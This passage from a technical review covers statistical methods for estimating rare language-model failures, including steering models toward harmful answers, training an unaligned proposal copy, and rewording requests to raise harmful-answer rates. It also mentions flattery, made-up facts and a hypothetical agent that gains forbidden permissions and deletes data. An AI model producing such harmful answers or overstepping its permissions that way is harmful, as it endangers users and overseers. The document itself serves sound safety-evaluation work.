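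Kim and colleagues also report that rarer failures go with larger gains. This holds when they compare the popcorn template with the others, but rarity can also reduce the gain. With 16 votes, Qwen's failures are 15 times rarer on the sugar template than on the harvest template, and more concentrated, with a largest distance of 0.939 against 0.878. Yet the gain is 6.9 on the sugar template and 17.1 on the harvest template. A likely reason is that the pilot finds too few failures on the sugar template to learn a proposal that represents the rest. Its 10,000 draws from P produce about 2 failures on the sugar template and 31 on the harvest template.

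### Testing the figure of 156

The study also publishes estimates with 99% intervals at a million samples, which allow a separate check. The margin of error for uniform sampling at the same sample size can be calculated from the failure rate. Dividing this margin by the published one and squaring the result gives the ratio of the variances, which should be close to the efficiency gain.

| Result with 16 votes | Failures per million | Published margin | Uniform margin | Variance ratio | Reported gain |
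|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, whale and remoras | 614 | ±15.0 | ±63.8 | 18 | 16.4 |
| Qwen, fruit harvest | 3,080 | ±34.8 | ±142.7 | 17 | 17.1 |
| Gemini, dice game | 3,350 | ±40.6 | ±148.8 | 13 | 11.5 |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 953 | ±13.7 | ±79.5 | 34 | 156.2 |

In the first three results, the reported gain agrees well with the variance ratio, but in the fourth it is more than four times as large. The published margin for that result corresponds to an RSE of 0.56%, but the study lists an RSE of 0.32% beside the gain of 156. Uniform sampling would need about 102 million inferences to reach 0.32%. The gain would therefore be 102 if importance sampling needed a million inferences to reach the same RSE, and 156 if it needed about 660,000.

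The two numbers probably come from pilots of different sizes, because the reported gain uses the best combination of pilot and final sample. If so, both can be correct, and a tester who runs only one pilot could get either. A gain of 34 would still be twice the next largest in the study. For planning, 34 is a safer figure than 156, and the median of 2.8 is safer than either for a new template whose failures are unknown.

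### What the templates can show

The cross-entropy method did not reduce the number of generations in Kim and colleagues' study, because they ran the models on about 100,000 variants of each template anyway. A tester with a template this small can run every variant and see which ones cause failures.

The study is better evidence for how the method would scale. Ten more blanks with ten values each would multiply the number of variants by ten billion but add only 100 probabilities to the proposal. Nobody could run every variant of such a template, but the loop would still work as long as a few values accounted for most failures. The study didn't test whether that holds for larger templates, because it used only templates that it could cover almost completely.

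Templates of this size also limit how rare a failure can be. A model that always fails on exactly one of 100,000 variants already has a failure rate of one in 100,000. The lowest rate the study estimated by importance sampling was 0.0170%, for gpt-oss with 24 votes, which is 17 times the failure rate of a model with 99.999% accuracy. Nine of the 27 pairs of model and template had no failures, and in a tenth pair Qwen had none with 8 or more votes. For these, Kim and colleagues use the exact upper bound instead. They expect patterns to emerge with a larger budget, but the cross-entropy method has not yet helped at the reliability level in the study's title.

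They also acknowledge that the method may do little better than uniform sampling when failures are diffuse, as they often are when a model is weak at a task. All three models are fairly small, because the extra compute a larger model needs is multiplied by the number of samples, votes and repetitions. It is not yet known whether the failures of frontier models are as concentrated.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the learned proposal to repair a model, for example by training the model on the values that make it fail. The repair would make the proposal obsolete. If training fixed 35 × 43 but not the scattered failures, most draws from the old proposal would test a multiplication the model now got right, and the tester would need a new pilot.

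The method may also work less well for single answers, which most chatbot users receive. In the simple model above, the failure rate for single answers is about 10%, and stubborn inputs account for only 0.7% of the failures. A proposal that changes only the inputs helps very little with the other 99.3%, because the same question sometimes gets a right answer and sometimes a wrong one.

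## Estimating failures that come from random variation in the output

If a prompt produces a failure only once in many attempts, changing the mix of prompts does not make that prompt fail more often, so the tester needs methods that deal with randomness in the output. Reweighting methods sample from an altered model that fails more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. Splitting methods keep the original model but copy partial responses that seem likely to end in failure. Extrapolation methods measure the failure rate where failures are common and extend the trend to where they are rare.

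For language models, low-probability estimation goes back to Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They studied how often, over random inputs, a model's most likely next token is a particular rare one. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes their importance sampling methods, which more often sample inputs that bring the model closer to producing the target token. In that problem, only the inputs are random and the output is a single token. A sampled response can contain hundreds of random tokens, which makes the importance weight much harder to control.

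### Why weights become unstable in long responses

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it. The importance weight of a response with L tokens is therefore also a product:

w(y) = [p(y₁)/q(y₁)] · [p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁)] · … · [p(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1})/q(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1})],

where p is the tested model and q is the proposal, the altered model that writes the response.

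Even differences that have nothing to do with failure make this product vary. Suppose that at certain points in a response the tested model chooses between "may" and "can" with equal probability, while the proposal chooses "may" 60% of the time. Each "may" multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and each "can" multiplies it by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The mean square of this factor is

0.5²/0.6 + 0.5²/0.4 = 1.042.

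After m independent choices, the penalty 1 + χ² in the formula for the efficiency gain is 1.042^m. The table is for a proposal that also makes failures 1,000 times as common.

| Choices between "may" and "can" | Penalty | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 665 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 130 |
| 100 | 59 | 17 |
| 200 | 3,500 | 0.3 |

With 200 such choices, the proposal is worse than uniform sampling. A typical failure has less than 2% of the average weight, so the estimate depends on a few failures with very large weights, which most tests miss.

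### Reweighting samples from a steered model

Steering shifts a model's internal activations while it writes, in a direction the tester has linked to some behaviour. Angell and colleagues use it to turn the tested model into a proposal that gives harmful answers more often. Stronger steering makes failures more common, but it also moves the proposal further from the tested model and makes the importance weights more variable. Angell and colleagues limit this in two ways.

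One way to limit the weights is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token. If the tested model has a share α of the mixture, each token's ratio is at most 1/α. But the ratios multiply, so the cap on the weight of a response of L tokens is 1/α^L, which is about 38,000 for α = 0.9 and 100 tokens. Hesterberg's defensive mixture draws each whole response from one model or the other. If it draws from the tested model with probability λ, the weight is at most 1/λ, whatever the response's length.

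The other is to let the steered model write only the first few tokens and the tested model write the rest, so that every later ratio is exactly 1. In the example above, switching after 10 choices would hold the penalty at 1.5 even in a response with 200 choices. This suits failures to refuse, because a reply that begins by agreeing to help often goes on to do so. It is less useful for failures that develop late in a response, because the tested model writes that part and fails at its usual rate.

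To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues sample from a random assortment of steered models on 10% of the prompts. They then pick the setting that gives the highest weighted log-probability to the harmful answers found (the cross-entropy criterion) and use it for every prompt.

For each of their 313 harmful requests, they drew 1,000 answers from the proposal and compared the estimate with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 from the tested model. The two generally agreed, and the paper reports that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also reports estimates of rates around 10⁻⁴ from just 500 samples. The reference rates themselves are very rough at that level:

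| True rate | Expected failures in 10,000 answers | RSE of the reference | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 10% | practically 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 32% | less than 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 316% | 90% |

At a rate of 10⁻⁴, agreement with the reference therefore shows only that the estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude. With a 20-fold saving, 500 samples give the same precision as 10,000 uniform samples, which at this rate is still an RSE of 100%.

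The comparison leaves out prompts with no harmful answers among the 10,000. For prompts with a true rate of 10⁻⁴, this removes 37% of them and raises the average reference for the rest to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. For a prompt with a true rate of 10⁻⁵, any reference that stays in the comparison is at least ten times too high.

Some of the estimates are far too low to check with 10,000 answers. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was 5 × 10⁻¹². Another language model then reworded the request in 25 ways without trying to defeat Phi-4's safety training, and the estimate for the worst version was 1.5 × 10⁻³. A test with uniform sampling supports such a large effect of wording. With 100 answers per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests, and to 61% when the researchers replaced each request with the rewording that had the highest estimate. Even a very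 precise rate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the rate when users ask the same thing in other words.

Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flatter the user or make up facts, using 20 leading prompts for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as uniform sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

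The method needs access to the model's weights, and the study covers only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. The same formula applies to reasoning models, but the importance weight must include a ratio for every reasoning token, even if the judge reads only the final answer. In a conversation, the importance weight is the product of the token ratios from all the model's turns.

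### Training the proposal

Steering of this kind needs examples of the failure, both to find a direction and to choose the settings. When failures are extremely rare, finding those examples is itself a rare-event problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by Yang, Mittal and colleagues, avoids this problem by training a copy of the tested model to serve as the proposal.

The training objective rewards a proxy for the failure that gives a useful signal even when no failure has occurred, and penalises differences between the two models' next-token probabilities at every step of the response. Failures stay rare if the penalty is too strong, but if it is too weak, the proposal learns to produce a few kinds of failure and misses the others. The method therefore adjusts the penalty during training according to how unequal the observed weights are. After 300 training steps of 128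 responses each, it freezes the proposal and draws fresh responses for the estimate.

The stand-in has to cover every important way the failure can happen, but it can also cover some harmless responses. Suppose the failure is that an AI agent gains permissions it should not have and then deletes data. The stand-in could be the delete command alone. Some samples would then be harmless attempts without the permissions, which wastes inferences but leaves the estimate unbiased. A stand-in that missed one common way of deleting data would be worse, because the proposal would rarely produce those failures, and each one it did produce would have a very large weight.

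Yang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a simple event, the appearance of a chosen token in a response of 10 to 50 tokens. They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. These events are far simpler than harmful behaviour, but a tester can measure their probabilities accurately without ever seeing them. At each step of an ordinary response, the model's next-token distribution gives the probability that the chosen token v comes next. Adding these up until v first appears gives

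Σ p(v | earlier tokens), over all steps before v has appeared,

and the average of this sum over ordinary responses is the probability of the event. For the rarest GPT-2 events with 50 tokens, this reference has an RSE of only 0.74%. If a real failure consists of one particular token, such as a forbidden command that is a single token, a tester with access to the next-token probabilities can use the same formula and needs no proposal at all.

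For events with probabilities from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷, the trained proposal was on average over 800 times as efficient as uniform sampling, with training included in the comparison. Its estimates can still be far from the truth. With 128 samples after training, the 95th percentile of the error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude for GPT-2 events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, so about one estimate in 20 was wrong by more than a factor of 15. If the true probability is 10⁻⁸, an error of that size would give an estimate of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

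More samples help. To bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten for responses of 50 tokens, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples and uniform sampling about 92 million. (Uniform sampling meets this loose standard once it has a 95% chance of seeing a single failure, at about 3/μ inferences.)

Training the proposal is worthwhile only when the event is rare enough. The next table gives results for the same factor-of-ten standard when three chosen tokens had to appear in a set order within 10 tokens.

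| Probability | Samples, uniform | Samples, trained proposal | Gain without training cost | Gain with training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 113 | 0.4 |
| 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 388 | 1.4 |
| 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |

The last two columns imply that preparing and using the proposal took about as much compute as generating 68,000 ordinary responses in each case. At this standard of accuracy, the method therefore saves compute only when the failure probability is below about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

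Failures that can happen in more ways are harder to estimate. When the three tokens could appear in any order, the proposal had to cover every ordering. For an event with a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, the gain was 11 including training. Gains were also usually smaller on Gemma-2, which has a vocabulary five times as large as GPT-2's.

A trained proposal can change its behaviour at each point in the response based on the text so far, which helps with longer outputs. Yang and colleagues also tried simpler proposals that add one fixed vector to the model's activations or output scores. These lost more of their advantage as the required accuracy rose. When they tuned the same vectors with a cross-entropy search instead of gradients, the gain on 50-token responses disappeared.

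### Splitting promising responses

Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their estimated probabilities. Suppose a response must pass through five stages to become harmful, and one in ten responses passes each stage. The probability of failure is 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵. If a tester starts 1,000 runs at each stage, continuing from responses that passed the previous one, the RSE is 9.5% for each step and 21% for the product. This takes 5,000 partial runs, while uniform sampling would need about 2.2 million responses for the same precision.

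Real responses have no such clear stages, so the tester has to judge which unfinished ones are promising. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method from molecular simulation. It starts with N empty responses, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats three steps:

1. The tested model adds a few tokens to every response.
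2. The method sorts the partial responses into groups that should have similar chances of ending in failure.
3. It gives every group about the same number of copies, and divides the group's total weight equally among them.

For example, if 95 of 100 partial responses look harmless and 5 look risky, each group gets 50 copies. The harmless copies have a total weight of 0.95, or 0.019 each, and the risky copies have a total weight of 0.05, or 0.001 each. A risky copy that ends in failure therefore adds 0.001 to the estimate, instead of the 0.01 it would add if all 100 responses had equal weight. The test samples risky beginnings ten times as often, and the estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups.

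The tested model writes every token, so the weights contain no token ratios and do not become unstable in the way described above. The grouping is the difficult part. Many copies of the same beginning also add less information than the same number of independent responses, particularly if the beginning is harmless.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to a small model that writes children's stories and used a classifier to score their toxicity. For one prompt, about 1.24 in 100,000 stories were toxic. They ran each version of the method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run.

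| How the method formed groups | Efficiency gain | Runs that found no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over all tokens, then toxicity score | 2.16 | 2.9% |
| Activations at the latest token from two layers, then toxicity score | 2.02 | 5.9% |
| Activations at the latest token from one layer, then toxicity score | 1.01 | 8.8% |
| Toxicity score only | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| Random | 0.18 | 91.2% |

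The toxicity score of a story's first few words poorly predicts how the story will end, so grouping by that score alone did worse than uniform sampling. Random grouping did worse still, because it copied harmless beginnings and dropped promising ones by chance. The best version used the model's internal activations early on and switched to the toxicity score later.

Even the largest gain, a factor of 2.16, is small. Reaching an RSE of 10% would still take about 3.7 million samples, compared with 8.1 million for uniform sampling. Splitting was much more likely to find at least one failure. Its best version found none in 2.9% of runs, while uniform sampling would find none in 84% of runs of the same size. A single run of that version was still imprecise, with an RSE of about 160%.

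The reference for this prompt comes from about a million stories, of which only 13 were toxic, so it has an RSE of 28%. This has little effect on the gains, which depend mainly on how much the estimates varied between runs. But the reference is too imprecise for its small differences from the average estimates to be evidence of accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also tested the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues, and a method called Twisted SMC that learns to guide each partial response towards the event. They do not list gains for either, but applying the same calculation to the published spread gives about 0.6 for steering and 0.5 for Twisted SMC, both worse than uniform sampling. Angell and colleagues found gains of 10 to 20 for steering, so its gain may not carry over to a new setting. The result does not show that steering fails in general, because the models and failures were different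 and researchers may not tune a competing method as carefully as its inventors do.

Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B, with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. Splitting with activations gave average estimates within 14% to 26% of the reference. The spread across five runs for each kind of request corresponds to gains of about 0.9, 0.6 and 5.3, but five runs are too few to show that any of these gains differs from 1.

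Splitting has an advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and estimated the new rate from the old samples. One version of splitting was off by 1.2%, while the steered proposal gave an estimate 58% too low because it had concentrated on the most toxic stories. A safety team that expects to revise its judge could use splitting to avoid sampling again.

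*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu (2026), applies splitting to the problem that Wu and Hilton posed. Its method moves a set of samples in stages through the space of the model's internal activations, towards activations that produce a rare target token, instead of copying partial text.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain that changes one part of a response at a time and randomly accepts or rejects each change. The chain samples from a tilted distribution, which makes responses with higher scores on some measure more likely. Dorman and colleagues run chains with different amounts of tilt and combine the results to estimate probabilities under the original model. Their experiments measure the readability of stories written by a small model. In a comparison by Yang and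 colleagues, the method was accurate for moderately rare events but found none with a probability below about 10⁻⁵, even with 1.38 times the computing budget of a trained proposal. A chain that makes small changes can have trouble reaching a rare kind of response if the responses in between all have low scores.

### Extrapolating from common failures

Extrapolation replaces some of the sampling with an assumption about how the failure rate changes. Reichherzer and colleagues apply it to models that developers have fine-tuned to avoid a mistake. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the next-token probabilities, which gives a series of altered models that make the mistake more and more often. If α is a model's position in this series, with α = −1 for the fine-tuned model and α = 0 for the base model, the logarithm of the failure rate is often nearly linear in α over part of the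 range.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. A line through four points, with 4,096 responses in total, gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of the directly measured rates for both the base and fine-tuned models. Measuring those rates directly took about 87 times as many responses.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), also use a series of models, which they create by interpolating between Qwen 3 4B and a less safe variant. They fit a line to the logarithm of the failure rate and report needing 30 times fewer responses than uniform sampling.

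Reichherzer and colleagues then reduce the number of labelled points from four to one. A line needs a height and a slope, and a single batch can supply both. The share of failures in the batch gives the height. For the slope, they use the identity

d ln P(α)/dα = average over failures of d ln p_α(y)/dα,

where P(α) is the failure rate and p_α(y) is the probability of response y. The right-hand side measures how quickly each failing response becomes more likely as α increases. The token probabilities from sampling are enough to calculate it, so the tester does not need a second batch.

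The batch should come from an α high enough to produce enough failures, but below the point where nearly every response fails and the line has already bent. To find it, Reichherzer and colleagues first scan a range of α values without labelling the responses, usually with 128 responses at each of 13 to 23 values. The scan measures how far the altered model has moved from the base model. This distance rises as failures become more common and levels off when they dominate. They then label one batch of 1,024 responses, taken at an α just below where the line seems to bend.

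The method was tested on 41 failure rates in short pieces of code, all with Qwen3-8B. Each rate had at least five failures in a direct count, and the lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the median error was a factor of about 1.4. Among the other four, the method overestimated one rate fivefold and underestimated another eightfold. On a subset where both methods gave results, fitting a line to four batches of 256 had a median error of a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for the single batch of the same total size.

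The number of labels affects accuracy less than the choice of α. In a wider set of 49 rates, 39 estimates were still within a factor of three with 256 labels, and 35 with 64. Uniform sampling with 1,024 labels found no failures for 30 of the 49. But raising α by one unit left only 6 of 35 estimates within a factor of three.

The same batch also gives an importance sampling estimate, which does not assume a straight line but can miss kinds of failure that the altered model rarely produces. Reichherzer and colleagues report the extrapolated estimate and use the importance sampling estimate as a check.

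Extrapolation takes fewer inferences, but the interval usually leaves out error in the assumed trend. If Δ is the distance in α from the batch to the model of interest, and the curvature of the line is never more than C, then

|ln(estimate/true rate)| ≤ error in ln(batch rate) + Δ · error in slope + C · Δ²/2.

An interval computed from the batch covers only the errors in the batch rate and the slope, because the batch can't be used to measure how the line bends further away. In the main example, the batch had 124 failures among 1,024 responses at α = 4.5, so the RSE of the batch rate was about 8%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away, so a standard error of 0.1 in the slope would typically put the estimate off by a further factor of 1.7, which a larger batch would reduce. If the line had a slight, constant curvature of 0.1, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 4.5, and more responses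 at α = 4.5 would not correct it.

Another form of extrapolation uses the prompts in a test to predict failures among the much larger number that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the highest failure rate among n prompts, which follows a power law in n. The forecasts cover up to three orders of magnitude more prompts than were tested. To save computation, Jones and colleagues often use the probability of one specific harmful response in place of a prompt's full failure rate.

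Estimates from importance sampling could replace that substitute, as Angell and colleagues point out. They use a simpler calculation that does not assume a power law. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure rate of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of prompts have a failure rate above τ, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 new prompts does. Angell and colleagues tested this on 7,725 reworded requests and found that they could use 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the rest well. But that 30% is only about 2,300 prompts, which contain little information about dangerous prompts rarer than one in 2,300. Forecasting further into the tail again requires assuming a trend, such as a power law.

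### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what access the tester has, then on how rare the failure is and how long the responses are. The lengths and rates in this table are ranges the studies tested or that follow from their results, not firm limits.

| Access | Failure rate | Response length | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses only | Any | Any | Uniform sampling, with an exact upper limit |
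| Ability to continue partial responses, and a signal that predicts failure | About 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² | Any in principle | Splitting |
| Next-token probabilities, for a failure that is one known token | Any | Tested up to 50 tokens | Averaging that token's probability |
| Model weights and examples of the failure | About 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | Any, if the opening tokens decide the outcome | Steered proposal |
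| Model weights, training compute and a stand-in for the failure | Below about 4 × 10⁻⁵ | Tested up to 50 tokens | Trained proposal |
| Token probabilities from two related versions of the model | Down to about 10⁻⁵ | Tested on short code | Extrapolation, with reweighting as a check |

Before setting up any of these alternatives, a tester should work out how many inferences uniform sampling would need. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an RSE of 30% takes about 11,000 inferences. That is less than a sixth of the number used to train a proposal in the three-token tests, and the resulting interval needs no assumptions about weights or trends. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the same precision takes 1.1 million inferences, so the alternatives become much more attractive.

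The choice of method also depends on how precise the estimate must be. An extrapolation that is off by a factor of three may be enough to tell whether fine-tuning has made a failure ten times rarer, but it is too inaccurate to compare two models whose rates differ by 30%. That comparison requires uniform sampling or importance sampling with weights that vary little.

Long responses limit the choice of method most. If an agent writes 20,000 tokens in one task, the importance weight is a product of 20,000 ratios, unless the proposal switches back to the tested model early on. None of these studies tested reweighting on responses nearly that long. Splitting at natural breaks, such as after each command, would avoid the token ratios, but it would need a signal that predicts failure many steps ahead. Without such a signal, uniform sampling is safer, because response length does not affect its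 precision.

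## When a narrow interval is wrong

The relative standard error (RSE) of an estimate comes from the same draws as the estimate itself, so it reflects how much those draws vary, but not the failures that no draw reached or the outputs that the judge labelled wrongly. An estimate can have an RSE of 1% and still be 30% too low or 100 times too high, and collecting more inferences may only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

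### Failures that the proposal never reaches

Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses, so μ = 10⁻⁵. A mistake the tester knows about causes 70% of the failures, and one the tester doesn't know about causes the other 30%. The tester's proposal produces the known mistake in half of its draws and the unknown one about once in a billion draws.

Ten thousand draws then give about 5,000 failures. If the proposal makes all the familiar failures more common by the same factor, each has a weight of 7 × 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and the estimate is

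5,000 × 1.4 × 10⁻⁵/10,000 = 7 × 10⁻⁶.

The relative standard error is 1%, and the 99% interval runs from 6.8 to 7.2 failures per million, but the true rate is 10 per million. Repeating the test would not reveal the error, because a second set of draws would almost certainly give nearly the same interval.

The estimator is still unbiased. One test in 100,000 draws an unknown failure, which has a weight of 3 × 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁹ = 3,000 and raises that test's estimate to 30%. The average estimate over all 100,000 tests is 10 per million, but nobody will run that many tests.

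Taking 10% of the draws from the original distribution P limits every weight to 10 but does little to reveal the unknown mistake. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 draws come from P, and the chance that any of them hits the mistake is 0.3%, so the interval is usually still 6.8 to 7.2 per million. The hit rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per draw, so the first hit takes about 3.3 million draws on average, compared with about 330,000 under uniform sampling. An early hit would also distort the estimate, because one failure with a weight of 10 in a test of 10,000 draws adds 1,000 per million, which is 100 times the true rate.

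The draws from P do limit the rate of failures that the proposal undersamples. If m draws from P contain no such failures, the rule of three puts their rate below 3/m with 95% confidence. The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as undersampled, for example by setting a cutoff on the weight. With 1,000 draws the limit is 3,000 per million, which makes the estimate of 7 per million look much less precise. Lowering the limit to 1 per million takes 3 million draws from P, as many as uniform sampling needs for the same limit. Collecting them as 10% of a mixture would take 30 million draws in all, so running them separately takes fewer draws.

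### Missed failures in tests of code security

Reichherzer and colleagues saw this happen on tasks from CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model's code works and is secure. In an encryption task, their fine-tuned model failed 21 times in 175,104 responses. The version they had altered to fail more often failed 309 times in 1,024. Reweighting those 309 failures gave an estimate of 0.013 times the directly counted rate, with a 95% interval from 0.0082 to 0.02 times that rate, so even the top of the interval was 50 times too low.

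None of the programs in the 21 counted failures appeared among the altered model's failures. The intervals come from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times and recalculates the estimate each time, but cannot add a program that is missing from the data.

| Task | Direct count, per million | Counted failures also found in the altered model | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct count | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count |
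|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 120 | 0% | 0.013 (0.0082 to 0.02) | 1.31 (0.75 to 2.31) |
| Loading a file, first version | 100 | 0% | 11 (0.19 to 52) | 0.86 (0.38 to 2.42) |
| Loading a file, second version | 80 | 12% | 0.041 (0.021 to 0.091) | 0.12 (0.058 to 0.26) |
| Signature key size | 90 | 94% | 0.80 (0.50 to 1.33) | 1.86 (1.15 to 3.07) |
| Text-pattern input | 190 | 97% | 1.08 (0.58 to 1.91) | 1.88 (1.28 to 2.81) |

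For all seven rates with an overlap of at least 90%, the reweighted estimate was between 0.80 and 1.37 times the direct count. But a tester can calculate the overlap only after making the direct count that importance sampling was meant to avoid.

Measuring how much of the estimate comes from a single response is one check that needs no direct count. In a separate experiment on 35 failure rates, Reichherzer and colleagues sampled from models altered more strongly than their method recommends. At one setting, a single response supplied 99.1% of one estimate. At the next setting, that response did not appear, and the estimate was 283 times too low. The median error across the 35 rates was only a factor of 1.33, so the problem was not visible in the median.

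A second estimate based on different assumptions can also help. For the encryption task, the extrapolated and reweighted estimates differ by a factor of 100, so at least one is wrong. But for the second version of the file-loading task, they differ by only a factor of three, and both are far below the direct count. Comparing estimates from two similar proposals is an even weaker check. Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted samples from a proposal chosen with a cross-entropy pilot, and their estimate for the encryption task was 0.016 of the direct count. Both proposals came from the same series of altered models and missed the same failures.

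Pinterest uses a related check when it measures what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). It uses risk scores from its safety models to decide which items to sample more often. When the scoring model changes, the team compares estimates based on the old and new scores, and sometimes an estimate that doesn't use the scores. The comparison with this last estimate is the most informative about missed content, because both scoring models may overlook the same violations.

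### Why the effective sample size can look healthy

When failures have unequal weights, a few can dominate the estimate. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted failures that would give about the same precision:

ESS = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², summed over the failures.

A hundred failures with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 100. If one failure has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the ESS drops to about 4.

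The ESS looks like an independent check on the RSE, but the two are linked by a simple formula. For n draws, the RSE calculated from the sample satisfies

RSE² = 1/ESS − 1/n.

Both numbers depend only on the weights of the failures that the test found. If the proposal almost never samples some failures, those failures have very large weights, but most tests find none of them, so the observed weights look even.

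The earlier model with an overall failure rate of 0.1% shows how misleading this can be. A known region holds 1% of the inputs and 90% of the failures, and the tester takes 90% of the draws from there. With 20,000 draws, the true RSE is 22%. The tester sees one of these results:

| Failures found outside the region | Share of tests | Estimated rate | ESS | Calculated RSE | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
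| 0 | 82% | 0.090% | 1,620 | 2.4% | 0.084% to 0.096% |
| 1 | 17% | 0.140% | 8 | 36% | 0.012% to 0.267% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.189% | 7 | 37% | 0.008% to 0.370% |

In most tests the ESS is at its maximum, and the typical interval excludes the true rate. The ESS drops sharply only when a test includes a failure outside the region, and then the interval contains the true rate. The 99% intervals contain the true rate in only about 20% of tests, allowing for chance variation in the number of failures inside the region. The normal interval fails because low estimates come with low standard errors, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true rate.

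A better approach is to treat the heavily weighted failures separately. In the first row, the tester found no failures in 2,000 draws from outside the region. By the rule of three, those inputs contribute at most about 0.15% to the failure rate, so the upper limit on the whole rate is about 0.24%, before allowing for the much smaller uncertainty inside the region. This limit is well above 0.096% because the test has sampled most of the inputs so little.

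In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size (ESS) can stay high even when an unseen kind of failure makes the true variance arbitrarily large. Standard checks on Markov chains have a similar weakness. In their tests on the rarest events, chains could pass the usual convergence check without having found a single failure.

### Bounds that hold for any number of draws

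The normal interval relies on the average of the weighted failures being close to normally distributed, which may take a very large sample when a few weights are large. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid this assumption. If no weight exceeds W, then with probability at least 1 − β,

μ ≤ estimate + √(2V · ln(2/β)/n) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

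where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The last term allows for large weights that the test may not have drawn. With a share λ of the draws from P, W is at most 1/λ, so the tester can calculate this term in advance.

The guarantee requires many draws when failures are rare. In the example with the unknown mistake, λ is 0.1 and W is 10. With 10,000 draws and 99% confidence, the last term alone is about 1.2%, or 12,400 failures per million. The resulting limit is correct but too loose to be useful when the true rate is 10 per million. Reducing the last term to 1 per million takes about 124 million draws. If none of the 1,000 draws from P failed, they would give a better limit on their own, with an exact one-sided 99% limit of 0.46%.

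At higher failure rates, the extra term matters much less. Dietrich and colleagues simulated a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights, and took 15% of a million draws from a learned region where failures seemed likely. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. Their upper limit was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from an exact limit under uniform sampling, each with a stated error risk of one in a million. The learned region missed some failures, but the other 85% of the draws came from the original distribution, so the weights stayed small and the extra term added only 0.004 percentage points.

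### Scoring estimates over repeated runs

Researchers often compare estimators by running each one many times against a known rate μ. The usual score is the relative mean squared error, the average of (estimate/μ − 1)². An estimate that is too low contributes at most 1, even if it is zero. An estimate ten times too high contributes 81, and one 100 times too high contributes 9,801.

Rare overestimates can therefore dominate the relative mean squared error, and a limited number of runs will probably miss them. For example, the proposal that produces the unknown mistake once in a billion draws, used without any draws from P, has a true relative mean squared error of about 9,000 with 10,000 draws, because one run in 100,000 gives an estimate of 30%. That is 900 times worse than uniform sampling, which has an error of 10. But a researcher who runs the proposal 100 times has a 99.9% chance of never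 seeing the 30% estimate, and would then calculate an error of about 0.09, which looks 110 times better than uniform sampling.

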